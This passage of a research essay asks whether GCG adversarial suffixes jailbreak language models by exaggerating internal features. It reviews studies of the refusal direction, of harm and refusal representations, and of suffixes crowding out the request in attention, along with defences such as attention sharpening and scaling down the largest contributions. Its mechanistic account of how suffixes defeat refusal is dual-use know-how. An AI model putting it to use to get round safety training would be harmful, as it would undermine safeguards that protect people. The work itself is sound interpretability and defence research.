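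The scan also probably underestimates how strongly natural text can activate the neuron. Pythia-12B processed about 300 billion tokens in training, roughly 600 times as many as the scan covered, and the full training data probably contains stronger examples than the best 64 from the sample. Some of what the search found is merely rare, such as the misspelling "exmaple", which activates the neuron strongly and which people do type. Part of the gap of 1 to 1.5 units may therefore reflect the size of the sample, although a larger sample would be less likely to contain the stacked phrases or the gibberish openings than a misspelling like this.

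### Random directions and unrelated triggers

To test more than the "for example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in the model's activations at each of seven layers. For each direction, they compared the highest activation the search reached with the highest in 100 million tokens of the Pile and the highest among 1,024 prompts of random tokens.

The random prompts did worst. For a typical direction, the search beat natural text when it could produce text of any kind. But when Thompson and colleagues counted only the more fluent prompts, those with a cross-entropy below 6, natural text did about as well or slightly better.

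This differs from the result for the "for example" neuron, where searched prompts were ahead even at a cross-entropy of 4. Part of the reason may be that the search was run sixty times on that neuron, and the runs varied a lot. Random directions may also usually represent nothing the model uses. They are a fair test of how far the search can push activations in general, but a poor guide to features shaped by training, such as those involved in refusal. If those features did behave like random directions, exaggeration would more plausibly explain gibberish suffixes than jailbreaks in fluent prose.

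A high activation is also hard to interpret when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many kinds of prompt drive the "for example" neuron to activations of up to 5, and example phrases dominate only above that level. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 has no such threshold. Its strongest prompts include words for components ("modules", "subsystem"), list numbers ("1:"), and the word "depending". The search pushed this neuron above 4.6, its highest activation on a natural example, but it's unclear what property the search exaggerated.

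Biological neurons can be just as hard to label. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning, and gives the example of a neuron that might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

Sparse autoencoders are a partial remedy for language models. These small networks re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and most of the features respond to one kind of thing. Thompson and colleagues had not applied their search to such features but thought it would be a very valuable extension. Searching on these features would make the claim of exaggeration more specific, because the experimenter could name the exaggerated property before starting the search.

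### Images that overdrive living neurons

Three studies from 2019 synthesized images that activated neurons in animals' brains more strongly than natural images did. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images using an artificial neural network as a model of the primate visual system. These images pushed the firing of chosen sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, above naturally occurring levels. The researchers also gained some independent control over whole populations of V4 neurons, though they described the method as not yet perfect.

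Experimenters cannot compute gradients through a living brain, so Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a genetic algorithm guided by the neurons' firing. They showed a monkey 40 synthetic images, kept the ten that made a neuron fire most, and produced 30 more by mixing and mutating the codes that the generative network turned into images. They repeated this for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

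They first tested the method on CaffeNet, an image classifier, where they could measure the natural range thoroughly. The evolved images often activated an artificial neuron more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For the neuron that stands for "honeycomb", the best evolved image produced about 1.4 times as much activation as the best photograph.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed reliably in 25 of them, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The range of responses to natural images was much less certain here, because the comparison sets contained at most 2,550 images. One site responded slightly more to photographs of the monkeys' caretaker in a protective mask and gown than to any image the algorithm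 evolved.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the evolved images exaggerated something real. They used an artificial network to measure how closely natural photographs resembled a neuron's evolved image, then showed the photographs to the same neuron. The neurons fired most for the evolved images, less for the most similar photographs, and least for those with middling or low similarity. This is what one would expect if the evolved images lay further along the same scale as ordinary objects. Ponce and colleagues similarly suggest that the images may lie on tuning axes that extend beyond anything the animal would normally encounter. The test doesn't require understanding the image, so an experimenter could adapt it to suffixes by looking for ordinary text that produces similar activations.

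In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues recorded how more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, responded to 5,000 natural images. Overnight they trained a network to predict these responses, then used gradients to synthesize the image that the network predicted would excite a given neuron most. Over the following days they showed the mice the images and recorded from the same neurons. They matched the images' brightness and contrast so that the synthetic ones could not excite neurons more just by being more intense.

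For one mouse, they also searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that should most excite each of 150 neurons, matching it to the synthetic image in size, position and contrast. Of these neurons, 114 responded more to the synthetic image. The difference was statistically reliable for 52 of them, while 11 other neurons responded reliably more to the natural patch and the remaining 87 showed no reliable difference. The effect is real, but counting all 114 neurons overstates it. The best natural patches looked strikingly similar to the synthetic images, so a stimulus can exceed the natural range by sharpening a familiar pattern, without looking strange.

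Later work has refined the method. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared altering a neuron's best image in directions chosen to preserve the response with altering it at random. The randomly altered images stayed closer to the original but drew only about 55% of the response, so an image can be close to an optimized stimulus without driving the neuron as strongly. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* synthesized images that minimize, as well as maximize, the response of neurons in macaques. Minimization is relevant to suffixes because an attacker wants a low value along the refusal direction.

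*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* reports that an optimized image scored four times as high as a photograph for the human face area, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a model of the brain, not a recording. The optimized image was greyscale and scored 0.339. A colour version scored almost the same, 0.343, but partly because of fine tinted texture over the face, which the paper describes as adversarial. An exaggerated face and a face mixed with meaningless texture can thus produce the same extreme value, so the value alone does not distinguish them.

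### Art as optimization for the eye

Evans extends the idea of superstimuli to people. He argues that ordinary vision and general intelligence are enough to understand and make pictures, without a special instinct or a learned visual language. His evidence is that networks trained almost entirely on photographs can already produce images with some of the properties of art.

He calls the process sensory optimization. Like feature visualization, it produces a superstimulus, but the result can also be in a different medium or style from the training images, as a woodcut differs from a real landscape. One of his examples is Deep Dream, which changes an image to increase the activation of a whole layer of a network. It turned the meatballs in a photograph into dogs' heads. The network had learned to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, so its features were best at distinguishing dogs.

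A painter has no gradients and works one stroke at a time. Evans replies that people can search by trial and error, plan ahead and learn from one another, so a succession of artists might gradually optimize a style that none of them could have found alone. He also cites an experiment from the 1960s in which two professors kept their son from seeing pictures until he was 19 months old. The boy recognized the first line drawings he saw, despite some brief accidental exposure to pictures before then.

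The argument makes it plausible that artists create superstimuli, but nobody had tested the idea systematically when Evans wrote. He concedes that photographs are already partly art, because people compose them to be easy to understand. He also doubts that sensory optimization can explain how art communicates ideas.

People can often recognize what Evans's images exaggerate. When researchers optimized images for the labels "dog" and "bird" on a network trained to resist adversarial changes, the results resembled animals, even though the network had only learned to tell animals apart. People and the network evidently use some of the same features to recognize animals. A gibberish suffix gives readers no comparable clue, so evidence that it exaggerates a feature has to come from measurements inside the model.

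### Why an attack may not need an extreme feature

The Pythia-12B experiments show that a search over tokens can push neurons and random directions in a language model past the values found in large samples of natural text. This does not mean that jailbreak suffixes do the same, because GCG scores only the model's answer.

When a search maximizes a neuron's activation, raising the activation from 9 to 10 improves the score as much as raising it from 1 to 2. GCG's score instead depends on the logarithm of the probability of a compliant opening. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.99 improves the score by 0.68, but raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01. Once a compliant opening is almost certain, exaggerating any feature further barely improves the score.

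Pushing a feature to an extreme value could be the easiest way to make compliance likely, particularly since GCG doesn't penalize strange text. But a suffix that shifts hundreds of features slightly, each within its natural range, can make compliance just as likely, and GCG would give it the same score.

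## Suffixes and the refusal direction

GCG optimizes suffixes to make a model comply with harmful requests it would usually refuse. If suffixes exaggerate any feature, the refusal direction is therefore an obvious candidate, and it is also the best-studied safety feature in language models. Suffixes do lower the activation along this direction. This counts as exaggeration if the activation falls well below its values on ordinary harmless requests, and as mimicry if it stops at those values.

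### How the direction is computed

Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the refusal direction *v* by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, using activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model's answer. This gives a different candidate at each layer, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. They tested directions by erasing them from the activations or adding them while the model ran. Erasing a direction replaces each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, where *u* is *v* scaled to length one. This sets the component of *h* along *v* to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

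The erasure result does not settle the matter, because although a value of zero is enough to stop refusal, zero may be an extreme value. The subtraction fixes only the distance between the two averages, not where zero lies. For example, if a model's harmless requests had values from 10 to 15 and its harmful ones had values from 20 to 25, zero would be far outside the natural range.

Finding that range requires measuring many requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports such measurements at one layer of an aligned model, where the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered formed cleanly separated groups. A suffix must therefore move a harmful request across a gap, and the request can then land anywhere in the range of harmless values without passing the far edge. The value along the direction strongly influences refusal, but it is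 not the only influence. Steering away from the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those that it answered.

### Where one suffix landed

Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix that worked on many requests in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation vector *h* and the refusal direction. This is the component of *h* along that direction divided by the length of *h*.

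Harmful requests had high values, which stayed high when the researchers appended a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the values fell close to those of harmless requests but not clearly below them, as expected from mimicry. The random suffix served as a control, showing that appended nonsense does not cause the drop by itself.

However, this result covers only one suffix in one model, and it compares averages, which can hide individual requests that fall below the harmless range. Cosine similarity can also hide changes in scale. An activation of −3 in a vector of length 30 and an activation of −9 in a vector of length 90 both give a cosine of −0.1. Most models rescale *h* before each layer uses it, so the cosine is probably the better guide to what later layers respond to, but experimenters should report both the cosine and the activation.

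Part of the drop may occur because the suffix dominates the model's attention, an effect that *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines.

### Ten thousand suffixes in each of four models

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the same direction on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, they used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimized for. This gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of 2,000 sampled answers.

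They described each suffix's effect with two numbers. Let *h* be the activations for a request alone and *h*′ the activations for the same request with a suffix. The suffix push is the distance that the suffix moves the request away from refusal:

push = *h* · *v* − *h*′ · *v*

The orthogonal shift measures how much else changes. If *p*(*h*) = (*h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²)*v* is the part of *h* that lies along the refusal direction, then

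orthogonal shift = ‖(*h*′ − *p*(*h*′)) − (*h* − *p*(*h*))‖

In a two-dimensional model where *v* is the unit vector along the first axis, a suffix that moves a request from (6, 2) to (0, 5) has a push of 6 and an orthogonal shift of 3.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from the push, the orthogonal shift and the request's value along the refusal direction before the suffix. The regression allowed for the fact that some requests are easier to jailbreak than others and some suffixes more effective. It gave these coefficients:

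| Model | Push | Orthogonal shift | Value before the suffix | Effect of one standard deviation of push on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 | × 21 |
| Vicuna | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 | × 32 |
| Llama 2 | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 | × 37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 (not reliable) | × 2.9 |

A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when one measure rises by a standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. In Qwen, a coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by *e*^3.05, or about 21. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. For a typical request and suffix in Qwen, the fitted chance of success is about 3%, and increasing the push by one standard deviation raises it to about 39%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it only from about 0.14% to 0.41%.

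Push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting value mattered more. When Ball and colleagues tested the orthogonal shift alone, larger shifts were associated with more success in all four models. When they added push to the regression, the shift's coefficient shrank in every model and turned negative in two. Suffixes that push hard probably also cause large orthogonal shifts, so some of the shift's apparent effect was due to push.

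The signs of the coefficients suggest that success depends on the request's final value along the refusal direction, *s* − *p*, where *s* is its starting value and *p* is the push from the suffix. If a model complies more often when this final value is low, compliance should rise with *p* and fall with *s*. The coefficients have these signs in all four models.

A large push is exaggerated only if it takes a request beyond the range of ordinary harmless requests. Suppose again that harmless requests have values from −3 to 1 and harmful ones from 4 to 8. A push of 9 takes a request at 8 down to −1, which is within the harmless range, but it takes a request at 4 down to −5, which is below it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the final value and the harmless range. Ball and colleagues instead compared their suffixes with bare harmful requests. The three most successful suffixes in each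 model greatly reduced the cosine similarity with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it. Since failed strings from the same search push less, the push is unlikely to be just a side effect of gibberish.

The regression cannot show whether the response levels off, because it assumes that, apart from small interactions between the measures, each extra unit of push adds the same amount to the log-odds. The fitted response therefore rises without limit even if the real one does not. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to reward a larger push, success rose and then fell. This is weak evidence of a bounded response, because a search that rewards push may miss other properties that make a model answer. They also ran regressions across models, but those concern transfer.

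### Safety concepts and their opposites

The refusal direction gives a single number, so it cannot show what else a suffix makes a request resemble. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as formality and casualness. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing the concept and 1,000 expressing its opposite. Each direction is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, which is also how the refusal direction is computed.

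They then used a faster version of GCG to find suffixes for 620 harmful requests in each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept they measured

shift = cos(*m*, *v*) − cos(*m*′, *v*)

where *m* and *m*′ are the average activations over a set of requests without and with the suffixes, at the last token before the answer. A positive shift is a move towards the opposite. Many of the largest shifts led away from safety concepts. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the cosine for "hypothetical framing resistance" fell by 0.196, in the direction of "hypothetical framing compliance".

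Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large value for one of these labels may come from a neighbouring or correlated direction. Many of the directions nearly coincide. In Qwen3-8B, those for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference have a cosine of 0.943, so one change inside the model can appear under many labels. The ten largest shifts in Llama-3.1-8B also include one from inclusive to exclusive design and one from guilt to innocence, neither of which is obviously related to jailbreaks.

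To test whether the shifts affect behaviour, they selected the five concepts that had shifted most at one late layer. They then added each direction in turn to the activations at the last token, with the suffix still in place. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully harmful. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B on 520 requests:

| Size of the push, relative to the length of *h* | Five safety concepts | Random directions |
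|---|---|---|
| 0.50 towards the opposites | 0.549 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 towards the opposites | 0.586 | 0.489 |
| 0.10 towards the opposites | 0.561 | 0.517 |
| None | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| 0.10 back towards safety | 0.439 | 0.512 |
| 0.25 back towards safety | 0.215 | 0.482 |
| 0.50 back towards safety | 0.079 | 0.377 |

(For random directions, which have no safe side, the rows above and below "None" are simply opposite signs.)

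Steering back towards the safety concepts cut the score from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering by the same amount in random directions cut it only to 0.377. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. In Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 0.101 to 0.091, but the suffixes had rarely worked on that model even before steering.

The bottom half of the table shows that these directions influence the answer, but not that the suffix had driven them to extreme values, because a strong enough push towards refusal should also stop a mimic. Arditi and colleagues used such a push to make models refuse even harmless requests.

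The top half bears more directly on exaggeration. Pushing further in the suffixes' direction raised the score by at most 0.06, and the largest push raised it less than the middle one did. The response looks close to its ceiling, but random pushes of the same size lowered the score, so large pushes evidently do some general damage. The gap between the concept directions and the random ones kept growing as the pushes got larger, from 0.04 to 0.10 to 0.15, so the response to the concepts may still have been rising, hidden by the damage.

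Scherbakov and colleagues compared requests with and without suffixes, but they did not compare the suffixed requests with the most extreme values in natural text. They had already scored 128,000 real chat exchanges and 128,000 web texts along the same directions to check the labels. Measuring such texts at the same token and layer as the suffixes would show the range of values that natural text produces.

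### Harm that the model still represents

The model refuses most of the harmful requests used to compute a refusal direction. The direction may therefore represent both the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal of it, and a suffix could change one without changing the other.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's request, but resembled those for accepted harmless requests at the last token of the fixed template that follows. The model therefore appears to represent harm mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly at the end of the template.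 Deleting the template's closing tokens cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues supported the distinction with a steering experiment. They gave the model a harmless request, then asked a question such as whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but no when they pushed them along the refusal direction. "No" is both the correct answer and the usual opening of a refusal.

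They then examined three kinds of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, and found that some reduce the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's representation of harm. Such an attack is a partial mimic because it matches a harmless request on the feature that controls the answer, but not on the feature that represents what the user wants. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation, widest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

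Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same division among finer-grained features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they identified a few features that contribute to refusal across seven categories of harm, and others that matter only for particular categories. Multiplying the category-specific features by −3 reduced the refusal features by about half in both models. Multiplying random features by −3 reduced the refusal features by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The representation of harm therefore helps cause refusal, and an attack can intervene between the two.

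GCG failed against both models, so Yeo and colleagues studied readable suffixes that used framing words such as "fictional" and "satirical". They measured

suppression = (*A* − *A*′) / *A*

where *A* and *A*′ are the activations of the refusal features without and with the suffix. The average was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama, which means that 28% and 65% of the activation remained. In one example from Gemma, the word "fictional" caused a sudden drop, after which forcing down the harm features had much less additional effect. The word seems to have interrupted the same path from harm to refusal. These suffixes weakened refusal without taking it anywhere unusual, but gibberish might act differently.

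### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

A suffix can leave the refusal value within its normal range and still put the model in an abnormal state overall, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, activations under one kind of optimized suffix stayed close to those under random suffixes, whereas direct steering moved them outside the normal distribution. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that suffixes optimized partly against the refusal direction produced a pattern of values along that direction, across layers, that neither harmless nor harmful prompts produce.

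Both findings can be right. A random suffix is strange text, so being close to one is less normal than being close to an ordinary request. A pattern across layers can also be unusual even if each value in it is ordinary. The second finding is evidence that some suffixes leave the region where natural prompts lie, but not yet that any single value is exaggerated. Unlike GCG, both searches also took the model's internal activations into account.

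### Can turning a feature down be supernormal?

A giant egg increases something that gulls respond to, while a suffix decreases refusal. For a direction in a model's activations, this difference depends only on which sign we choose. Reversing *v* turns the refusal direction into a compliance direction, and a fall from 6 to −9 becomes a rise from −6 to 9. Peak shift in animals is ambiguous in the same way, since Hanson's pigeons could equally be described as preferring less of the unrewarded colour. A suffix that causes a decrease can therefore count as a supernormal stimulus if it meets the same conditions as one that causes an increase.

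The features of a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, are normally either inactive, with a value of zero, or active, with a positive value. Zero is the lowest value they can take and by far the most common, so a suffix that reduces a refusal feature to zero leaves it within its natural range. Yeo and colleagues set the harm features to negative values, which no prompt could produce.

Silencing a feature of this kind removes an obstacle, which restores the ordinary response but gives no reason to expect a stronger one. Similarly, if Tinbergen's red egg had been repainted in a neutral colour, birds would presumably have responded to it only as strongly as to any other egg of that shape.

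It could still lead to exaggerated activation elsewhere, for example if refusal normally suppresses a feature for "the answer begins here" and the suffix also activates that feature directly.

### Testing mimicry against exaggeration

The published measurements do not include a direct test, but the necessary experiment is simple. The experimenter keeps the refusal value within its natural range while the suffix stays in place, and sees whether the model refuses again. The lower limit of that range has to come from many ordinary harmless requests, and the experimenter has to check each successful attack separately because averages can mislead. The experimenter also has to raise the value at every later layer where it falls below that layer's own lower limit, because the model can otherwise recreate the low value.

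A return to refusal needs a control before it counts as evidence of exaggeration. In the experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues, large random pushes alone lowered the harmfulness score by 0.15, so the experimenter should also apply random changes of the same size as the one being tested. If those stop the attack equally often, the return to refusal shows only that the suffix is fragile.

It is harder to measure whether the response is stronger than normal, because models already answer nearly all ordinary harmless requests. One way around this ceiling is to add the refusal direction in increasing amounts and record how much it takes to make the model refuse. If a suffix is a supernormal stimulus, a request with that suffix should need a larger amount than any harmless request. Suppose a model refuses once the value along the refusal direction reaches 3. An ordinary harmless request at 0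 would need an added 3, as would a suffixed request that perfectly mimicked it, while a suffixed request at −9 would need 12.

Scherbakov and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked whether their steering harmed normal use. They applied the same kind of push towards safety to 100 ordinary instructions. With the largest push, Qwen3-8B refused 0.6% of them and gave substantive answers to 99.1%. A push of that size had removed most of the harmful content from its answers to suffixed requests. This suggests that the suffixed requests were closer to refusal than harmless requests are.

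This is evidence, though not decisive, against exaggeration along these directions in Qwen3-8B. The researchers changed only the last token at one layer, and later layers could still use information from the harmful words elsewhere in the prompt. If the model still represented the request as harmful, as Zhao and colleagues found for certain jailbreaks, a modest change might have restored refusal even from an unusually low starting value.

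## Suffixes that crowd out the request

A language model represents each token in a prompt using only that token and the ones before it, so a suffix placed after a harmful request cannot change how the model represents the request. Any sign of harm in that representation is still there when the attack succeeds. The suffix has to act at later positions, which draw on both the request and the suffix. It could contribute so much there that the request has little effect.

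Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested this idea in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They studied the closing tokens of the fixed template that follows the user's message. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these tokens, so the request and the suffix must both influence the answer's opening through that position. If a suffix contributes more there than ordinary text ever does, it could be a supernormal stimulus in that respect, even if the value along the refusal direction stays normal.

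### How attention divides its weight

Information moves between positions through attention heads, of which each layer has several. At a given position, a head computes a query vector *q* and compares it with a key vector *kᵢ* from each token *i* that the position can see. The comparison gives a score,

*sᵢ* = *q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the list of numbers in each key. The head then turns the scores into weights:

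α*ᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*)

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a prompt has ten request tokens and ten suffix tokens, all with a score of 2, so each group gets half the weight. If the suffix's scores rise to 4, its share rises to 88% and the request's falls to 12%, even though the request's scores have not changed.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests, with suffixes 60 tokens long. For each head, they divided the attention weight on the request during the attack by the weight on the same request without a suffix, measured just before the model's first output token. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. In a typical head, the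 unoptimized suffix therefore removed about a fifth of the request's original attention, and optimization removed about another half.

Hu and colleagues found the same crowding out in two attacks that use readable text instead of gibberish. One, AutoDAN, surrounds the request with an optimized scenario, and the other puts a series of example conversations before it. The researchers replaced all of the added text with the letter "x", then gradually restored it. As more of the text returned, attention to the request fell and the attacks succeeded more often.

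### The dominance score

A token can receive a lot of attention and still have little effect, because the attention weight α*ᵢ* only determines how much of the token's content, the value vector *zᵢ*, the head passes on. Token *i* contributes *cᵢ* = α*ᵢzᵢ*, and the attention output *y* is the sum of the contributions from all tokens and heads. The layer uses *y* to update the activations at that position.

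The dominance score measures the share of *y* that comes from one stretch of the prompt. If *c_T* is the sum of the contributions from stretch *T*, the share is

*D_T* = (*c_T* · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

The dot product counts only the part of a contribution that lies along the direction of the total. The scores of all the stretches add up to 1, and a stretch whose contribution points against the total has a negative score.

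Here is an invented case with one head and two-dimensional vectors, treating each stretch as a single token:

| Stretch | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.2 | (−5, 15) | (−1, 3) | 0.20 |
| Suffix | 0.4 | (10, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.64 |
| Template | 0.4 | (2.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.16 |

The contributions sum to *y* = (4, 3), so *y* · *y* is 25. For the suffix, *c_T* · *y* is 4 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 16, so its dominance is 16/25 = 0.64. The template receives as much attention as the suffix but has only a quarter of its dominance, because its value vector is shorter. The request's contribution is almost as long as the suffix's (3.2 against 4), but it mostly points in a different direction from the total.

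### The path from the suffix to the answer

Before measuring dominance, Ben-Tov and colleagues checked that the closing template tokens matter. They left the suffix in the prompt but blocked these tokens from attending directly to it, and the attacks almost always failed.

This result could have been different, because each token of the answer could still attend to the suffix as the model wrote it. That path was evidently rarely enough by itself. Whether the model refuses or complies is usually settled by the time it writes its second or third word.

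In the reverse test, copying the attention output at the closing template tokens from a successful attack into a run where the attack had failed usually made the failed attack succeed. This attention output is therefore nearly always necessary for an attack to succeed and usually sufficient.

Both experiments show where the effect occurs but not how large it is. A suffix that imitated a harmless request would have to act through the same tokens, and blocking them would defeat it just as well. However, the experiments rule out explanations in which the suffix works mainly by influencing the later words of the answer.

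Successful attacks produce answers on the requested subject, so the suffix does not erase the request entirely. It only needs to dominate where the model begins its answer. Later tokens of the answer can still attend to the request, which is intact because it comes before the suffix.

Parts of the model still register the harm during a successful attack. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attention heads that jailbreaks exploit from heads that keep registering harm, and uses the latter to detect attacks without further training. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. "Crowding out" therefore fairly describes what happens at certain positions and in certain heads, but not in the whole model.

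### More dominant than other text

Any text between the request and the answer takes some share of the attention output, so a high dominance score means little without a comparison. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others.

Of the study's findings, this one most resembles a supernormal stimulus, because the comparison includes readable text meant to have the same effect. But it compares typical values, and showing exaggeration requires a comparison with the most extreme natural ones. The ordinary prompts most likely to have extreme scores are those in which one part naturally outweighs another, such as a long document followed by a short question, or a request followed by strict formatting instructions. If a few such prompts matched the suffixes' dominance,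 the suffixes would be unusual but still within the natural range.

The researchers next asked whether dominance could explain why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. They compared the dominance of 350 suffixes with their universality, the fraction of requests on which each one succeeded. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the Spearman correlation was 0.55. This correlation would be 1 if ranking the suffixes by dominance and by universality gave the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

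A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Its square is 0.30, so dominance rank accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality rank. With 350 suffixes, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but many suffixes must be more or less universal than their dominance would suggest. The content a suffix contributes presumably matters as well as the amount. A suffix could fill the attention output with content unrelated to complying, and there would then be no particular reason to expect the model to comply.

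The correlation could also arise if success itself raised the dominance score. Universal suffixes succeed more often, so they would then score higher even if dominance did not help them. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore looked separately at failed attempts and found that the more universal suffixes were still more dominant, so the correlation is not merely a by-product of success. Some third property could still make a suffix both dominant and universal, and only an intervention can test that.

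### Turning down the largest contributions

As a defence, Ben-Tov and colleagues multiplied the top 1% of contributions by 0.1 while the model ran, leaving the prompt unchanged. In three models, this cut the attacks' success rate from about 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%. The models lost little of their performance on ordinary tasks.

In the invented case, applying the change to the suffix reduces its contribution from (4, 0) to (0.4, 0). The attention output becomes (0.4, 3), and the suffix's dominance falls from 0.64 to about 0.02. The request's dominance rises from 0.20 to 0.94, even though its contribution does not change.

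Of the published experiments on suffixes, this one comes closest to testing whether the effect depends on an abnormally large value. It selects contributions for their size, weakens them while keeping the suffix in place, and measures the model's response. The results on ordinary tasks act as a partial control, because ordinary prompts also have a top 1% of contributions. Weakening those mostly left the models' performance intact, whereas the attacks depended much more heavily on their largest contributions.

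This falls short as a test of exaggeration because every prompt has a top 1% of contributions, even if none of them is abnormal by the standard of natural text. The scaling also removes far more than the excess. Suppose that contributions in ordinary prompts reach a length of 2. A test for exaggeration would shorten the suffix's contribution from 4 to 2, which would give an attention output of (2, 3) and leave the suffix with a dominance of 0.31. Shortening it to 0.4 also removes most of what ordinary text could have contributed, so it would probably defeat a suffix that only mimics ordinary text too.

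The steering results from Scherbakov and colleagues suggested that a suffixed request may also be close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where any interference could change the outcome. Most ordinary tasks are far from that boundary, so a better control would shrink equally large contributions in harmless requests that the model answers but nearly refuses.

Hu and colleagues tested a defence that does almost the opposite, and their results give another reason for caution. Their method, attention sharpening, divides the attention scores by a temperature below 1 before converting them into weights, which makes the large weights larger and the small ones smaller. This also made several kinds of jailbreak less successful, while the models kept their performance on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

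Sharpening can restore attention to the request if the suffix's share consists of many small weights. For example, one request token might have a weight of 0.2, and twenty suffix tokens might have 0.04 each, or 0.8 together. A temperature of 0.5 squares every weight and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the request token's share from 20% to 56%. But if a single suffix token holds the whole 0.8, the same sharpening raises its share to 94%.

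The first case resembles heterogeneous summation in gulls, where several ordinary cues add up to an unusual total. The second is closer to exaggeration of a single cue. Hu and colleagues allow for both outcomes, and suggest that even the second could stop an attack, because a model that attends almost entirely to the suffix may lose track of the harmful request. Attacks fail both when experimenters shrink the largest contributions and when they enlarge the largest weights, so failure alone is weak evidence that any value was too large before the intervention. The two studies used different models and attacks, so applying both interventions to the same suffixes would help.

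### Tokens that attract attention

In ordinary text, language models usually give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* describes sinks as crucial for fluency and identifies the circuit that produces them. Long repetitions of a token disrupt this circuit, as do certain sequences without repetition, so a useful mechanism can go wrong on strings that training did not prepare it for.

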